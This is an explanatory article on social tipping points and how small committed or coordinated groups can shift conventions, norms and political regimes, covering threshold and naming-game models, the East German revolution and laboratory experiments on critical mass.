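# Tipping points in society and the leverage of small coordinated groups

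## What is a social tipping point, and when could a small group exploit one?

A social tipping point is a level of adoption or participation past which feedback carries a change through most of a population without further pushing. In an office, for example, everyone may shake hands because everyone else does. Then a few people start offering a fist bump, which at first causes only fumbling. If enough of them keep at it, their colleagues come to expect a fist bump more often than a handshake, and going along becomes easier. Each person who switches makes the fist bump a safer guess for the next. After a few weeks the office has switched, and the new greeting continues without effort from the people who started it.

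Some theories of social change apply the same reasoning to whole societies. In *Social Tipping Points*, Tavoni and Pizziol count support for same-sex marriage in the United States, the decline of smoking and the end of foot binding among the more abrupt examples of social change. Such cases suggest that a small, determined and well-organised group might change the views or behaviour of a population many times its size. It is harder to establish whether a group could do this deliberately than whether tipping points exist.

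### The four marks of tipping

Researchers have used the term loosely. When Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, went through 71 papers, they found 23 different features in the definitions, many of them overlapping, and reduced these to four:

- Abruptness: the response is out of proportion to the cause, so that a few more converts change little at one level of adoption and a great deal at another.
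- Self-reinforcing feedback: each change makes further change more likely.
- More than one stable state: the population would stay put under the old arrangement, and would also stay put under the new one.
- Limited reversibility: taking away the original push does not bring the old state back.

Feedback alone is common, and usually too weak to tip anything. In 2026 Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, expressed its strength as a gain, g:

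Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Here Δx(t) is the change in one round, and g is how much further change each unit of it produces. Suppose ten people switch and g is 0.8. They bring over eight more, who bring over about six, and the total levels off near 50. If g is 1.1, each round is larger than the one before, and the change continues until few people are left to convert or something weakens the feedback.

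Change can be fast without tipping. A snowstorm can empty a city's streets in an hour, but they fill again once the ploughs have been through. The spread of smartphones is less obvious, since it involved network feedback and considerable lock-in, but Abrams and colleagues exclude it because it lacked a sharp threshold. Tipping can also be slow. An ice sheet may take millennia to collapse after it passes the critical point. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work in which a new social state can also emerge gradually after a sudden trigger.

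Limited reversibility is the feature of tipping points that fits societies least well. Milkoreit and colleagues point out that fashions return, opinions revert and people undo revolutions. The users of a messaging platform can all leave it if they manage to coordinate the move. In social cases, limited reversibility means roughly that a change will not reverse by itself, though people may still reverse it.

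### Where the term came from

The underlying mathematics dates from the 1880s, when Henri Poincaré studied how a small change in a system's conditions can produce a different kind of behaviour. The social term came from research on American housing. *Metropolitan Segregation*, a 1957 Scientific American article by the political scientist Morton Grodzins, described white residents who would accept a few Black neighbours but began to move out once the Black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a "tip point". The tip point varied between cities and neighbourhoods. Grodzins cited a study of Chicago that found no mixed neighbourhood between 1940 and 1950 where this turnover had stopped once it began.

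The economist Thomas Schelling turned this observation into a model in the early 1970s. White residents in the model differ in how large a non-white share they will tolerate. The least tolerant leave first, which raises the non-white share past the limit of the next least tolerant. As Easterly (2009) explains in *The Tipping Point*, this chain reaction can drive out even the less prejudiced residents. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* extended the idea to applause, jaywalking, attendance at seminars, bank runs and political revolutions. In the same year, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a closely related model of riots.

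The evidence on the original housing case is mixed. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein looked for sudden breaks in census data from 1970 to 2000 and found tipping-like behaviour in most cities, at minority shares ranging from 5% to 20%. Easterly, however, asked in his article's subtitle whether the tipping point was "mythological".

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the phrase "tipping point" famous, first in a 1996 New Yorker article and then in the book that grew from it (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Gladwell, who had reported on AIDS, told BookBrowse that the term came from epidemiology. He treated fashions and crime waves as social epidemics. One of the book's best-known examples is Hush Puppies, a fading shoe brand that a few young people in New York's East Village began to wear. *Situationism*, The New Republic's review of the book, gives the brand's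 annual sales as 30,000 in 1994 and 1.8 million in 1996.

Climate scientists took up the term soon afterwards. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a 2005 lecture by James Hansen and a 2007 commentary by Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber. Lenton and Schellnhuber argued that climate policy had to tip the economy away from carbon to keep the climate from tipping. Much of the later research on social tipping has had the same practical aim of finding out how to cause it.

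Kopp and colleagues think the term "tipping point" now does more harm than good. It covers ocean currents, social cohesion and food waste, and the word "point" suggests a precision that the research rarely has. Their criticism is fair when applied to societies, since none of the social science papers that Milkoreit and colleagues reviewed actively used the mathematics from which the concept derives. That is a good reason to check which of the four marks each supposed tipping point has.

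### Conventions, norms and committed minorities

The office greeting is a convention, a behaviour people follow because others follow it, even though another would have worked as well. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the group settles on one. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as solutions to coordination problems. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still more or less the received view.

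People follow a social norm partly because others follow it, as with a convention, but also because others expect them to and often disapprove of anyone who doesn't. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls beliefs about what others will do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others think one ought to do normative expectations. According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that people prefer to conform on condition that they have such expectations. Before dropping a convention, a person needs to believe that others are dropping it too. A norm can be harder to shift because the person may also need to believe that others will not mind.

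Critical mass is the smallest share of a population whose commitment is enough to tip the rest. Economists have a similar concept, the "smallest tipping set", which Heal and Kunreuther work out in *Social Reinforcement*. It is the smallest group whose change of behaviour moves everybody else from one equilibrium to another. A committed minority consists of people, or artificial agents, who always promote one option and never switch, whatever others do. An early adopter who gives up after a month is not committed in this sense, though writers on the subject often stretch the phrase to cover trendsetters and early adopters.

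Leverage is the size of the change a group causes relative to its numbers and resources. Headcount alone can be misleading, since ten people who change a city's habits by spending a billion dollars have less leverage than ten who make the same change with leaflets.

### Three ways for a few people to matter

A small group can start a cascade, in which each person's action brings the next person past the threshold at which they will act. Greta Thunberg protested alone in August 2018, and a year later the Fridays for Future movement had six million people, according to Tavoni and Pizziol. But a protest can grow that large without changing policy or habits. The often-quoted rule that 3.5% of a population is enough to bring down a government is one attempt to link the size of a protest to political change.

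A group can also win over or occupy the institutions that make and enforce the rules. The population then changes its behaviour because the rules have changed. Grodzins's article describes suburban towns that kept Black families out by requiring two acres or more for every house, then waived the requirement for developments they liked. A builder near Philadelphia wanted to sell to Black buyers but expected building inspectors to ruin the business by ordering pipes moved a fraction of an inch every afternoon. Many white residents approved of such methods, but a few officials could apply them without reaching any threshold of public adoption. Lobby groups use the same route when they press governments to keep a policy that suits a concentrated interest.

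Finally, a small group may take power in a coup without broad public support if soldiers obey it and civil servants keep working. Coups have therefore needed supporters in institutions such as the army and civil service. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI in place of those supporters.

These routes can combine, as when a wave of protest frightens a parliament into passing a law and the law then changes habits. The evidence for each still needs to be judged separately. A faction that captures a ministry may have enormous leverage, but its success is no evidence that the population was near a tipping point.

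### What makes a tipping point exploitable

A small group can exploit a tipping point only if one exists, the group can locate it in advance and reach it with its own resources, and the resulting cascade produces the change the group intended.

Most of the research is about whether social tipping points exist. In one well-known experiment, a committed minority of about a quarter was enough to overturn a convention among the participants. That is good evidence that such thresholds can occur among people. But the experimenters designed the game, chose the number of committed players and gave the group a ready-made alternative. An activist has to find a suitable setting, enough committed people and an alternative, and the population may have no tipping point.

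A tipping point is hard to locate because the threshold moves. Abrams and colleagues give the example of electric cars, where the critical level depends on purchase price, charging stations, battery range, what other people drive, government incentives and the price of petrol. High petrol prices can make up for a shortage of chargers, so no single number marks the threshold. The studies that Everall and colleagues compiled put the critical mass anywhere from 10% to 43% of the population, so a group with 15% might be well past the threshold or only about a third of the way there. Everall and colleagues place the tipping point where adoption is accelerating fastest, at the peak of the second derivative of the adoption curve, but nobody can be sure where that peak is until the curve has been drawn.

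A quarter of a group of 24 is six people, but even 10% of a country of 50 million is five million, which is not a small group. Money may partly make up for a lack of numbers, but Tavoni and Pizziol regard the cost-effectiveness of deliberate tipping as an open question. Opponents can also make tipping harder, for instance with misinformation that strengthens people's attachment to the status quo.

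A group that tips a population may still not get what it wanted. Tavoni and Pizziol note that researchers do not yet know what to expect when rival minorities push in different directions. The old state may survive, or the population may settle into one that the group considers worse. Some cascades also start without anyone intending them. The East Village wearers of Hush Puppies were not trying to rescue a shoe company, so even if Gladwell read their story correctly, it is evidence of tipping but not that anyone could have planned it.

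Grodzins's article describes perhaps the nearest thing in the early literature to an exploitable tipping point. Real estate operators, who could collect more revenue from overcrowded buildings, spoke openly among themselves about "tipping a building" or "tipping a neighborhood". They presumably knew the rough threshold from experience, they had the means to tip a single building, and they wanted the turnover. Grodzins did not measure how often they succeeded. Much of their leverage came from exclusion that other people had set up elsewhere, which confined Black families to a few districts. Grodzins thought that fewer areas would have tipped if those families had been free to live wherever they could afford.

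### What coordination adds to numbers

A small group can pass a tipping point by acting at the same time, even if its members would not reach it acting separately. Suppose ten office workers prefer the fist bump to the handshake. If each tries it in a different month, they confuse their colleagues and go back to shaking hands. If they agree to start on the same Monday, their colleagues encounter the new greeting several times a day and may begin to use it themselves.

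Agreement also helps members act consistently. Colleagues learn what to expect much more easily from someone who always offers the fist bump than from someone who alternates. Members who have promised each other to persist are more likely to get through the early period, when the new behaviour is awkward and brings them no benefit.

Placement matters because many behaviours spread by complex contagion, in which people need encouragement from several contacts before they change. Ten people in one department can provide that encouragement to everyone around them, which they couldn't do if each worked on a different floor. Everall and colleagues therefore advise building a critical mass inside tight, trusting communities, and warn against relying on a few very well-connected individuals.

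Secrecy can both help and hinder a small group. It denies opponents time to organise, which can be decisive for people planning to take over an institution or a state. But a cascade needs visible adoption, because people can't follow a change they don't see. A group can get round this by acting openly while hiding that its members coordinated. For example, ten colleagues who have made a pact can appear to have decided independently. Their coworkers will then give their example more weight than it deserves, but will have a reason to discount all ten at once if the pact comes out.

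## How can a few people shift a whole population in theory?

Most theories of how a few people can shift a whole population are threshold models or coordination models. In threshold models, people join an action such as a riot or a protest once enough others have joined. In coordination models, people choose between conventions and want to match whoever they meet. The critical mass can be one person, a tenth of the population or nearly half of it, depending on the model and its settings.

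### Granovetter's riot

Mark Granovetter's 1978 model describes a crowd that may or may not riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before joining seems worth the risk. Someone who fears arrest has a high threshold, because arrest becomes less likely as more people riot. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone.

Suppose 100 people in a square will each join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 are rioting.

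If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting to see at least two rioters, so nobody would join. This raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but cuts the number of rioters from 100 to one. Granovetter observed that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. So a crowd's behaviour can be a poor guide to what its members are like.

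Coordination can make up for the lack of anyone with a threshold of 1. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 agrees in advance to start alongside the first rioter, the other joins them, and then everyone else does.

For a large population, the model reduces to one line:

x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

Here x(t) is the share of the population taking part in round t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. Participation grows while F(x) is greater than x and stops growing at the first point where they are equal. A small group can start a cascade only if enough people are willing to join at every stage.

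### Cascades in finite populations

Granovetter's crowd is unusual in having exactly one person for each threshold. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, the physicist Fontanari (2026) derived a formula for how many people take part when one person starts and everyone else has a random threshold. If each of the other 99 people is equally likely to have any threshold from 1 to 100, there is a 37% chance that nobody joins the instigator and only a 1% chance that everybody does. On average, about 12 people take part.

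The average size of a cascade grows only with the square root of the population. In a population of a million, one instigator sets off a cascade of about 1,250 people on average, or roughly one person in 800.

Large cascades are rare in this model because they can fail at any step. The most willing recruit must have a threshold of no more than 1, the next a threshold of no more than 2, and so on. Fontanari (2026) explains in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* that having many people with fairly low thresholds isn't enough. If a crowd stalls at 20, a thousand people who would each join a crowd of 50 still won't join it.

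In a second paper, *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) extended the results to starting groups of any size. When all thresholds are equally likely, the chance that everybody joins equals the starters' share of the population, so it grows only in proportion to their number. Ten people out of 100 have a 10% chance, compared with 1% for a lone instigator.

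But if most people have middling thresholds and few have very low or very high ones, adding a tiny part of the population to the starting group can determine whether everyone joins, which gives those extra people very high leverage. In one example of this kind, Ishikawa and Fontanari found a critical mass of one-ninth of the population, or about 11%. With a starting group slightly smaller than that, the cascade stalls with about a quarter of the population taking part, while with a slightly larger one, everyone joins.

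In a finite population the boundary is blurred, because the people in it may happen to be slightly more or less willing than average. When the starting group is exactly one-ninth of a very large population, the population tips half the time. The width of the uncertain range is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size. For 10,000 people, the limiting formula gives a chance of success below 1% when the starting group is one percentage point too small, and above 99% when it is one point too large. For 100 people the range is ten times as wide, about 20 percentage points. These figures are rough, since simulated populations still differed visibly from the formula at ten million people. But they suggest that a small organisation has no sharp tipping point even where a large country would.

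Some populations have no tipping point. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that when a large enough cluster of people will join only if nearly everyone else has, participation rises smoothly with the size of the starting group and never reaches everyone. More effort by activists in such a population would bring steady gains in participation, but no sudden jump.

### Hidden opinions and East Germany in 1989

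People in Granovetter's crowd can see who is rioting. The economist Timur Kuran asked what happens when people also hide what they think. Kuran's 1989 model distinguishes a person's private preference from the one they express in public, and preference falsification is the gap between the two. People profess support for a government they dislike because they could lose a job, a university place or their freedom if they opposed it openly. *Now Out of Never*, published in 1991, applied the model to Eastern Europe.

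Falsification also has a drawback, since most people find it unpleasant to keep saying things they don't believe. As public opposition grows, opposing the government becomes safer and pretending to support it brings fewer rewards. Each person who dislikes the government has a threshold, the level of public opposition at which they will stop pretending. It depends on how much they dislike the government, how much pretending bothers them and how severely they expect to suffer for speaking out.

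In a hypothetical society of ten people, each person joins the open opposition once it reaches a certain percentage of the population. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. One dissident speaks out, which puts opposition at 10%, too low for anyone else to join. Then an official humiliates one of the two people with a threshold of 20%, lowering that person's threshold to 10%. That person joins the dissident, which brings opposition to 20%. Others then join one by one until nine of the ten are in open opposition. Eight of those nine had appeared loyal, and only one person's threshold had changed.

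East Germany was Kuran's main example. In the local elections of May 1989, the authorities reported that nearly 99% of voters had backed the official candidates. In September a few thousand people joined the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. About 70,000 marched on 9 October. Many feared that the security forces would shoot, but they did not. Two weeks later the crowd was several times larger. On 9 November the government opened the Berlin Wall.

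Several events had lowered people's thresholds. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it seem unlikely that Soviet troops would rescue the East German government, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria, which allowed thousands of East Germans to leave. Each peaceful march also made the next one look less dangerous. In Kuran's account, the later demonstrators already thought the system was bad, and the early ones showed them that it was becoming possible to say so.

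Kuran expected revolutions of this kind to keep surprising people, including those who take part. A discontented citizen knows their own feelings but can't see how many others share them, or how large a crowd those others would need before joining in. Even a well-informed dissident sees the same public loyalty whether the country is one incident away from revolution or decades away. Small differences in thresholds can also decide the outcome, so even a good estimate of average discontent would not be enough to predict a revolution. In a survey a few months after the Wall opened, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

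A revolution tends to look inevitable afterwards. Once a government has fallen, its sincere supporters have a reason to claim they always hated it, and people who hated it in secret can now say so. Historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent, and it becomes hard to understand why nobody saw the revolution coming.

Nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, which is why the model predicts surprise and also why it is hard to test. An analyst who already knows the outcome can always choose thresholds to fit it. Kuran's argument is therefore more persuasive as an explanation of why forecasters fail than as a way to forecast. It is also discouraging for a small group that wants to exploit a tipping point. East Germany may well have been near one for years, but such a group would have had no reliable way to tell. It could only have kept trying, at considerable risk, and most of its attempts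 would have looked like failures.

### Choosing between conventions

Economists model the choice between two conventions as a coordination game. Two people meet, and each chooses the old convention or the new one. If both choose the old one, each gets a payoff of a. If both choose the new one, each gets b. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

Suppose that a share p of the population uses the new option. A player who meets people at random can expect to get bp from the new option and a(1 − p) from the old one. The new option is better when

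p > a/(a + b)

If two conventions are equally good, a player switches to the new one once more than half the population has switched. If the new one is three times as good, the threshold falls to a quarter. Both conventions are stable once established, because nobody gains by switching alone. People in an office may keep shaking hands even if they would all prefer fist bumps.

This simple version is not promising for small groups. If everybody has the same payoffs and knows what share of the population uses each option, nobody outside the committed group switches until p passes a/(a + b), and then everybody does. The committed group must therefore reach that level by itself, which means more than half the population when the options are equally good.

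A government or another trusted authority can remove the need for a critical mass by changing what everyone expects others to do. In 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. Drivers expected each other to switch at the same time, so nobody had to wait for a critical mass to go first, which would have been dangerous.

### How limited memory lowers the critical mass

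People rarely know what share of a population uses each option. They go by their own recent encounters, which can be unrepresentative. If 20% of encounters show the new option, someone who remembers only the last three has about a 10% chance of having seen it in most of them. For someone who remembers the last 11, the chance is about 1%. People with short memories are therefore more likely to switch early by accident, and each switch makes the new option a little more common for everyone else.

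Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, used a model of this kind to predict the result of their experiment with people. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, later derived its critical mass with algebra. Let c be the share of the population that is committed to the new option, and let everyone else follow the majority of their last M encounters. Q(p) is the chance that most of M encounters show the new option when its overall share is p. Committed people always use the new option and the rest use it with probability Q(p), so its share settles where

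p = c + (1 − c)Q(p)

The case of M = 3 is simple enough to solve by hand. A person uses the new option if it appeared in two or three of the last three encounters:

Q(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Putting this into the first equation and solving for c gives

c = p(1 − 2p) / [1 + p(1 − 2p)]

This is the committed share that would hold the new option steady at p. It is largest when p(1 − 2p) is largest, which happens at p = 1/4. There p(1 − 2p) equals 1/8, so

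c = (1/8) / (9/8) = 1/9

If the committed share is below one-ninth, the new option stalls before everyone uses it. With 10% committed, for example, it stalls at a sixth of all encounters. Above one-ninth, it spreads until everyone uses it. The numbers match those in Ishikawa and Fontanari's crowd because the equation is the same. Random memories affect a population in much the same way as a mixture of thresholds.

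The critical mass rises as people remember more encounters. The values below are illustrative calculations for a very large population in which people meet at random and regard the two options as equally good. Those for 25 encounters and for unlimited memory come from Wyse and Foxall, and the others follow from their equation. When the number of remembered encounters, M, is even, ties can occur, and people then choose each option half the time. This gives exactly the same result as remembering one encounter fewer.

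| Encounters remembered (M) | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any committed group, given enough time |
| 3 or 4 | 11.1% |
| 5 or 6 | 16.5% |
| 11 or 12 | 24.2% |
| 25 | 31% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 50% |

For M = 12, the calculation gives about 24%. Centola and colleagues got 24.3% for large populations when they simulated the model with the same memory length. The agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't separate evidence about people, since both figures come from the same model. The choice of 12 was based on the experiment, where a memory of 9 to 13 encounters fitted participants' behaviour well and correctly predicted 80% of their choices. Across that range, the equation gives a critical mass of about 22% to 26%.

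The well-known 25% figure therefore depends on how much people remember in one particular game, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect it to be universal. People may behave differently with a long-held custom, such as shaking hands, than with an invented name they have used for half an hour.

The equation also accounts for limited reversibility, one of the four marks of tipping. If the committed people leave after everyone has switched, c falls to zero, but p = 1 is still a solution. Everyone keeps using the new option because everyone they remember meeting used it. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, linked the same equation to a simple climate model in which extreme weather affects opinion and opinion affects emissions. In their simulations, the date at which opinion tipped strongly affected later temperatures. But they chose the settings so that opinion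 would tip in about half of the runs, so the model cannot show how likely tipping is in reality.

### The 10% threshold

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) is the source of a much-quoted estimate that a committed 10% of a population can convert everyone else. The paper uses a version of the naming game, in which randomly paired players try to agree on a name for something. Players in this version have only two options, A and B, and can hold either or both.

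The committed minority holds opinion A, and everyone else starts with opinion B. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. A speaker who holds both opinions picks one at random. If the listener doesn't yet hold that opinion, they add it. If they already hold it, both people keep it and drop the other.

The critical mass is 9.79% of the population. Below that level, a few people adopt A and others waver, but the population settles into a state where most still hold B. A long run of lucky encounters will eventually convert everyone in a finite population to A, but the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above 9.79%, the wait grows only logarithmically, and doubling the population adds a fixed amount. In a country of millions, A would therefore take over fairly soon if its supporters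 exceeded the critical mass, but practically never if they fell short of it.

The change comes with little warning. Just below the critical mass, about 65% of the population still holds only B, the old view. An opinion poll would show a comfortable majority for it, although a slightly larger committed minority would be enough to eliminate it.

The 10% figure assumes that people lose nothing by changing their minds, that a single conversation is enough to make someone consider the other view, and that nobody is committed to B. The main calculation also assumes that anyone can meet anyone else, though Xie and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour in simulated random networks. They recommend the model for cases where people lose little by switching or change without much deliberation, so it would fit slang better than religion.

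Small changes to a model's rules can also change how large a committed group must be to win. Wyse and Foxall compared two versions of a model in which people remember two encounters. If undecided people keep updating their memories, a committed group of any size eventually wins. If they instead adopt whichever option they hear next, the critical mass is between 7% and 8%. It would be hard to tell from watching people which rule they follow.

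Xie and colleagues mention the American civil rights movement as a possible precedent because it began shortly after the Black share of the population passed 10%. The comparison is weak because that share includes all Black Americans, not only those committed to a campaign, and because segregation kept Black Americans from mixing freely with everyone else. Their share of the population had also been higher in 1900 than in 1950.

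### When the other side is committed too

Many campaigns face opponents who are just as committed. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, added a second committed group to the same model, so that some people always hold A and others always hold B. Neither group can win everyone over, but one can win over most of the uncommitted people.

In a simulated network of 200 people, 10% were committed to A, 10% were committed to B and everyone else started with B. After 2,500 time steps, uncommitted people who had switched to A made up only about 5% of the population. When five more people were committed to A, bringing the share to 12.5%, most of the network switched within 250 steps.

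The challengers need more people when they face committed opponents, but a smaller lead. They need nearly 10% of the population if they have no committed opponents, while 12.5% was enough in the simulated network against an opposing group of 10%, a lead of 2.5 percentage points. The required lead shrinks further as the opposing group grows, and reaches zero when that group makes up about 16.2% of the population.

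When two competing committed groups each make up more than 16.2% of the population, there is no tipping point, and extra supporters bring only gradual gains. Xie and colleagues suggest that the American deadlock over whether humans are causing climate change might be an example of competing committed groups. If both sides of such a dispute are above that level, a small group's best strategy is ordinary persuasion, and its leverage will be modest.

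Rivals can also hinder each other when they want similar things. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action*, modelled a population in which many movements recruit from the same pool. Everyone starts alone, and each person joins a movement once it is large enough to meet their threshold. If people are willing to join a group of any size, they are all recruited before any movement can grow large, which leaves hundreds of tiny groups, half of them pairs.

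Raising people's thresholds makes them wait for larger movements before joining, and up to a point this helps one movement absorb nearly everyone. If thresholds go slightly higher, too few people are willing to start a movement and almost everyone stays alone. The model exaggerates the problem because people can't change groups and groups can't merge, while real campaigns often form coalitions. Still, it shows why enthusiasm alone may not produce a mass movement, and why a small group that gets others to agree on one cause could have more influence than one that recruits for its own cause.

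### What the small numbers depend on

The low estimates of critical mass leave out the cost of switching. The coordination game shows how much it can matter. Suppose that switching costs k, and that a player expects n more encounters with the new option's share staying where it is. The player should switch only when

p > (a + k/n) / (a + b)

Suppose that matching the other person in an encounter is worth £1 under either convention, and that switching costs £5. Someone who expects 100 more encounters will switch when the new convention's share passes 52.5%, while someone who expects only ten will wait until it passes 75%. This is one reason to expect a new greeting to spread more easily than a new railway gauge.

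Attachment to the old option works in a similar way. Centola and colleagues found that a bias towards the established convention raised the critical mass in their model only slightly. But the people in the model were somewhat reluctant to switch, and none would rather lose money than give up the old convention. Anyone who would is in effect committed to the other side, so the results for competing groups apply.

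Most of the calculations also assume random mixing, so that everyone is equally likely to meet a committed person. Granovetter recognised that people pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. Departures from random mixing can make tipping easier or harder. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a committed minority of unusually active communicators could be about a tenth the size of one chosen at random and still tip the population. It also found that partisan divisions made the majority harder to convert. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), committed agents moved around a simulated network, and the population tipped in most settings given enough time. The committed agents' mobility sped up the change more than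 any other factor. For a campaign with limited money and patience, how long tipping takes may matter more than whether it would happen eventually.

The models are least realistic about organised opposition. Most of them have none, and where Xie and colleagues include it, the opposing group stays the same size whatever the challengers do. Real opponents can recruit when they see they are losing. A government can also raise everyone's threshold by punishing the first people to protest, or stop a cascade by removing the few people its early steps depend on. In Granovetter's original crowd, the police would need to remove only the person with a threshold of 1. But they would have to identify that person, which may be as hard for them as for the organisers when people hide their opinions.

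## Do experiments with people find tipping points?

Several teams have found tipping points in experiments with people. In an experiment, unlike in a real crowd, researchers can set the rewards, plant a committed minority of any size, and start again with a new group. How hard it was to reach a tipping point depended on what participants stood to lose by switching, and some groups never tipped.

### The naming experiment

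Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online in 2015 and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face throughout the game. In each round the software paired two members at random, and both typed a name for the person in the picture. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but they didn't know who their partner was or how many people were in the group.

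Every group soon settled on a name. Once nearly everyone was using it, some confederates working for the researchers all began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. The new name, such as "Mary", had often caught on in earlier games, so it was about as good as the old one. The other players couldn't tell who the confederates were.

The ten groups were paired by size, with confederates making up less than 25% of one group in each pair and at least 25% of the other. The new name failed in all five groups with the smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%. Players who tried it drifted back to the old name, and on average only 6% of those who weren't confederates were using it at the end. In all five groups with the larger minorities, a majority adopted it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the others had switched by the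 end, and where they made up 31%, everyone had.

In one of the pairs, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. This is plausible because one person is a large part of a small group. In a group of 24, five confederates are 21% and six are 25%.

Before running the trials, Centola and colleagues fitted the limited-memory model to earlier naming games on the same website and predicted a critical mass of about a quarter. The trials matched that prediction, which is better evidence for the model than fitting it to the results afterwards would have been. The result also counts against the 10% threshold from the older naming-game model, at least for this game, since minorities twice that size failed.

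Ten groups aren't enough to locate the threshold precisely, however. None had a minority between 21% and 25%, and the average trial lasted only about 45 rounds. In games that short, the model's boundary can fall anywhere from 20% to 30%. If someone repeated the experiment, a 22% minority might well succeed and a 27% minority might fail.

### What the 25% figure leaves out

Centola and colleagues warned that 25% wasn't universal, but the finding was publicized less carefully. Centola's university headed its press release *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. The environmental campaigner George Monbiot wrote that the best hope was to tip society, and put the threshold at roughly 25% of the population. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, also found the figure in Scientific American, The Atlantic and Harvard Business Review, and had often heard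 climate activists cite it as a reason for optimism. In 2026 Shymanski and colleagues still gave 20% to 30% as the typical range for conventions.

Özden admires the experiment but doubts that it tells us much about climate change or eating meat. People aren't attached to a name they have just made up for a stranger's face, but many regard eating meat as part of their tradition. Özden cites research that puts the tipping point at 50% to 65% even for a choice as minor as using reusable mugs instead of disposable cups.

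The names were arbitrary because a better new name might have succeeded on its merits rather than through the confederates' persistence. The design is well suited to testing whether a committed minority can tip a convention at all, but it can't show how large a minority would be needed to change meat eating.

A strong preference for the old convention makes a big difference to the critical mass, although Centola and colleagues found that a bias towards it raised the critical mass only slightly. In one of their cases, a match on the old option is worth twice as much as a match on the new one, so someone who remembers 12 encounters switches only after seeing the new option in more than eight of them. The limited-memory equation then gives a critical mass of just over 40%, compared with 24% when people have no preference. On this point, Özden's objection is stronger than the published reply.

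Özden also objects that participants earned money for matching each other. People who buy electric cars or meat substitutes often pay more, and someone who switches for a cash reward may not have changed their mind. But the payments didn't favour the new name. Anyone who switched while most of the group still used the old one could expect to lose money. People also gain by using the same messaging app as their friends, even though nobody pays them to. Diet is different, because cost and taste probably matter more to most people than eating what everyone else eats.

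Özden's last objection, from a blog post by Peter Licari, is that life isn't a series of one-to-one encounters. People learn what is normal from families, groups of friends and the media. Later experiments gave participants information about the whole group, and some of those groups tipped as well. Tipping therefore doesn't require private encounters, though more information did not always make it easier.

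### When people have a stake in the old norm

Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, compares agreeing on words to choosing a side of the road, as Sweden did in 1967. In both cases people care only about matching others, everyone has the same preferences, and these don't change. Efferson thinks most other coordination problems are more complicated. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, designed a game in which none of these conditions holds.

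In one laboratory experiment, 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego were divided into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each round, the software paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, and blue became the norm in all 54 societies. Preferences then began to change. In every round, each person who still earned more from blue had a 10% chance of starting to earn more from green instead. After enough rounds, everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched to green.

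Participants knew that this was happening, but switching was expensive. When two people chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the one with the less common colour paid more. The first people to try green therefore paid the most. There were no confederates, so the change had to come from ordinary participants willing to lose money for a while.

Let b be the extra amount a person earns from their preferred colour, and d the largest possible penalty. Someone who prefers green, and who thinks only about the current round, does better by choosing it once the share of people choosing green passes

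0.5 − 0.5(b/d)

Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold. It is 43% if the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of the penalty.

Some people will switch earlier because they think their example will bring others round. Someone who expects to speed up the change by r rounds has an individual threshold of

0.5 − 0.5(1 + r)(b/d)

Suppose r is 2. In a society with a tipping threshold of 30%, this person's own threshold is below zero, so they will switch first. In a society with a tipping threshold of 43%, they will wait until 29% of the others have switched.

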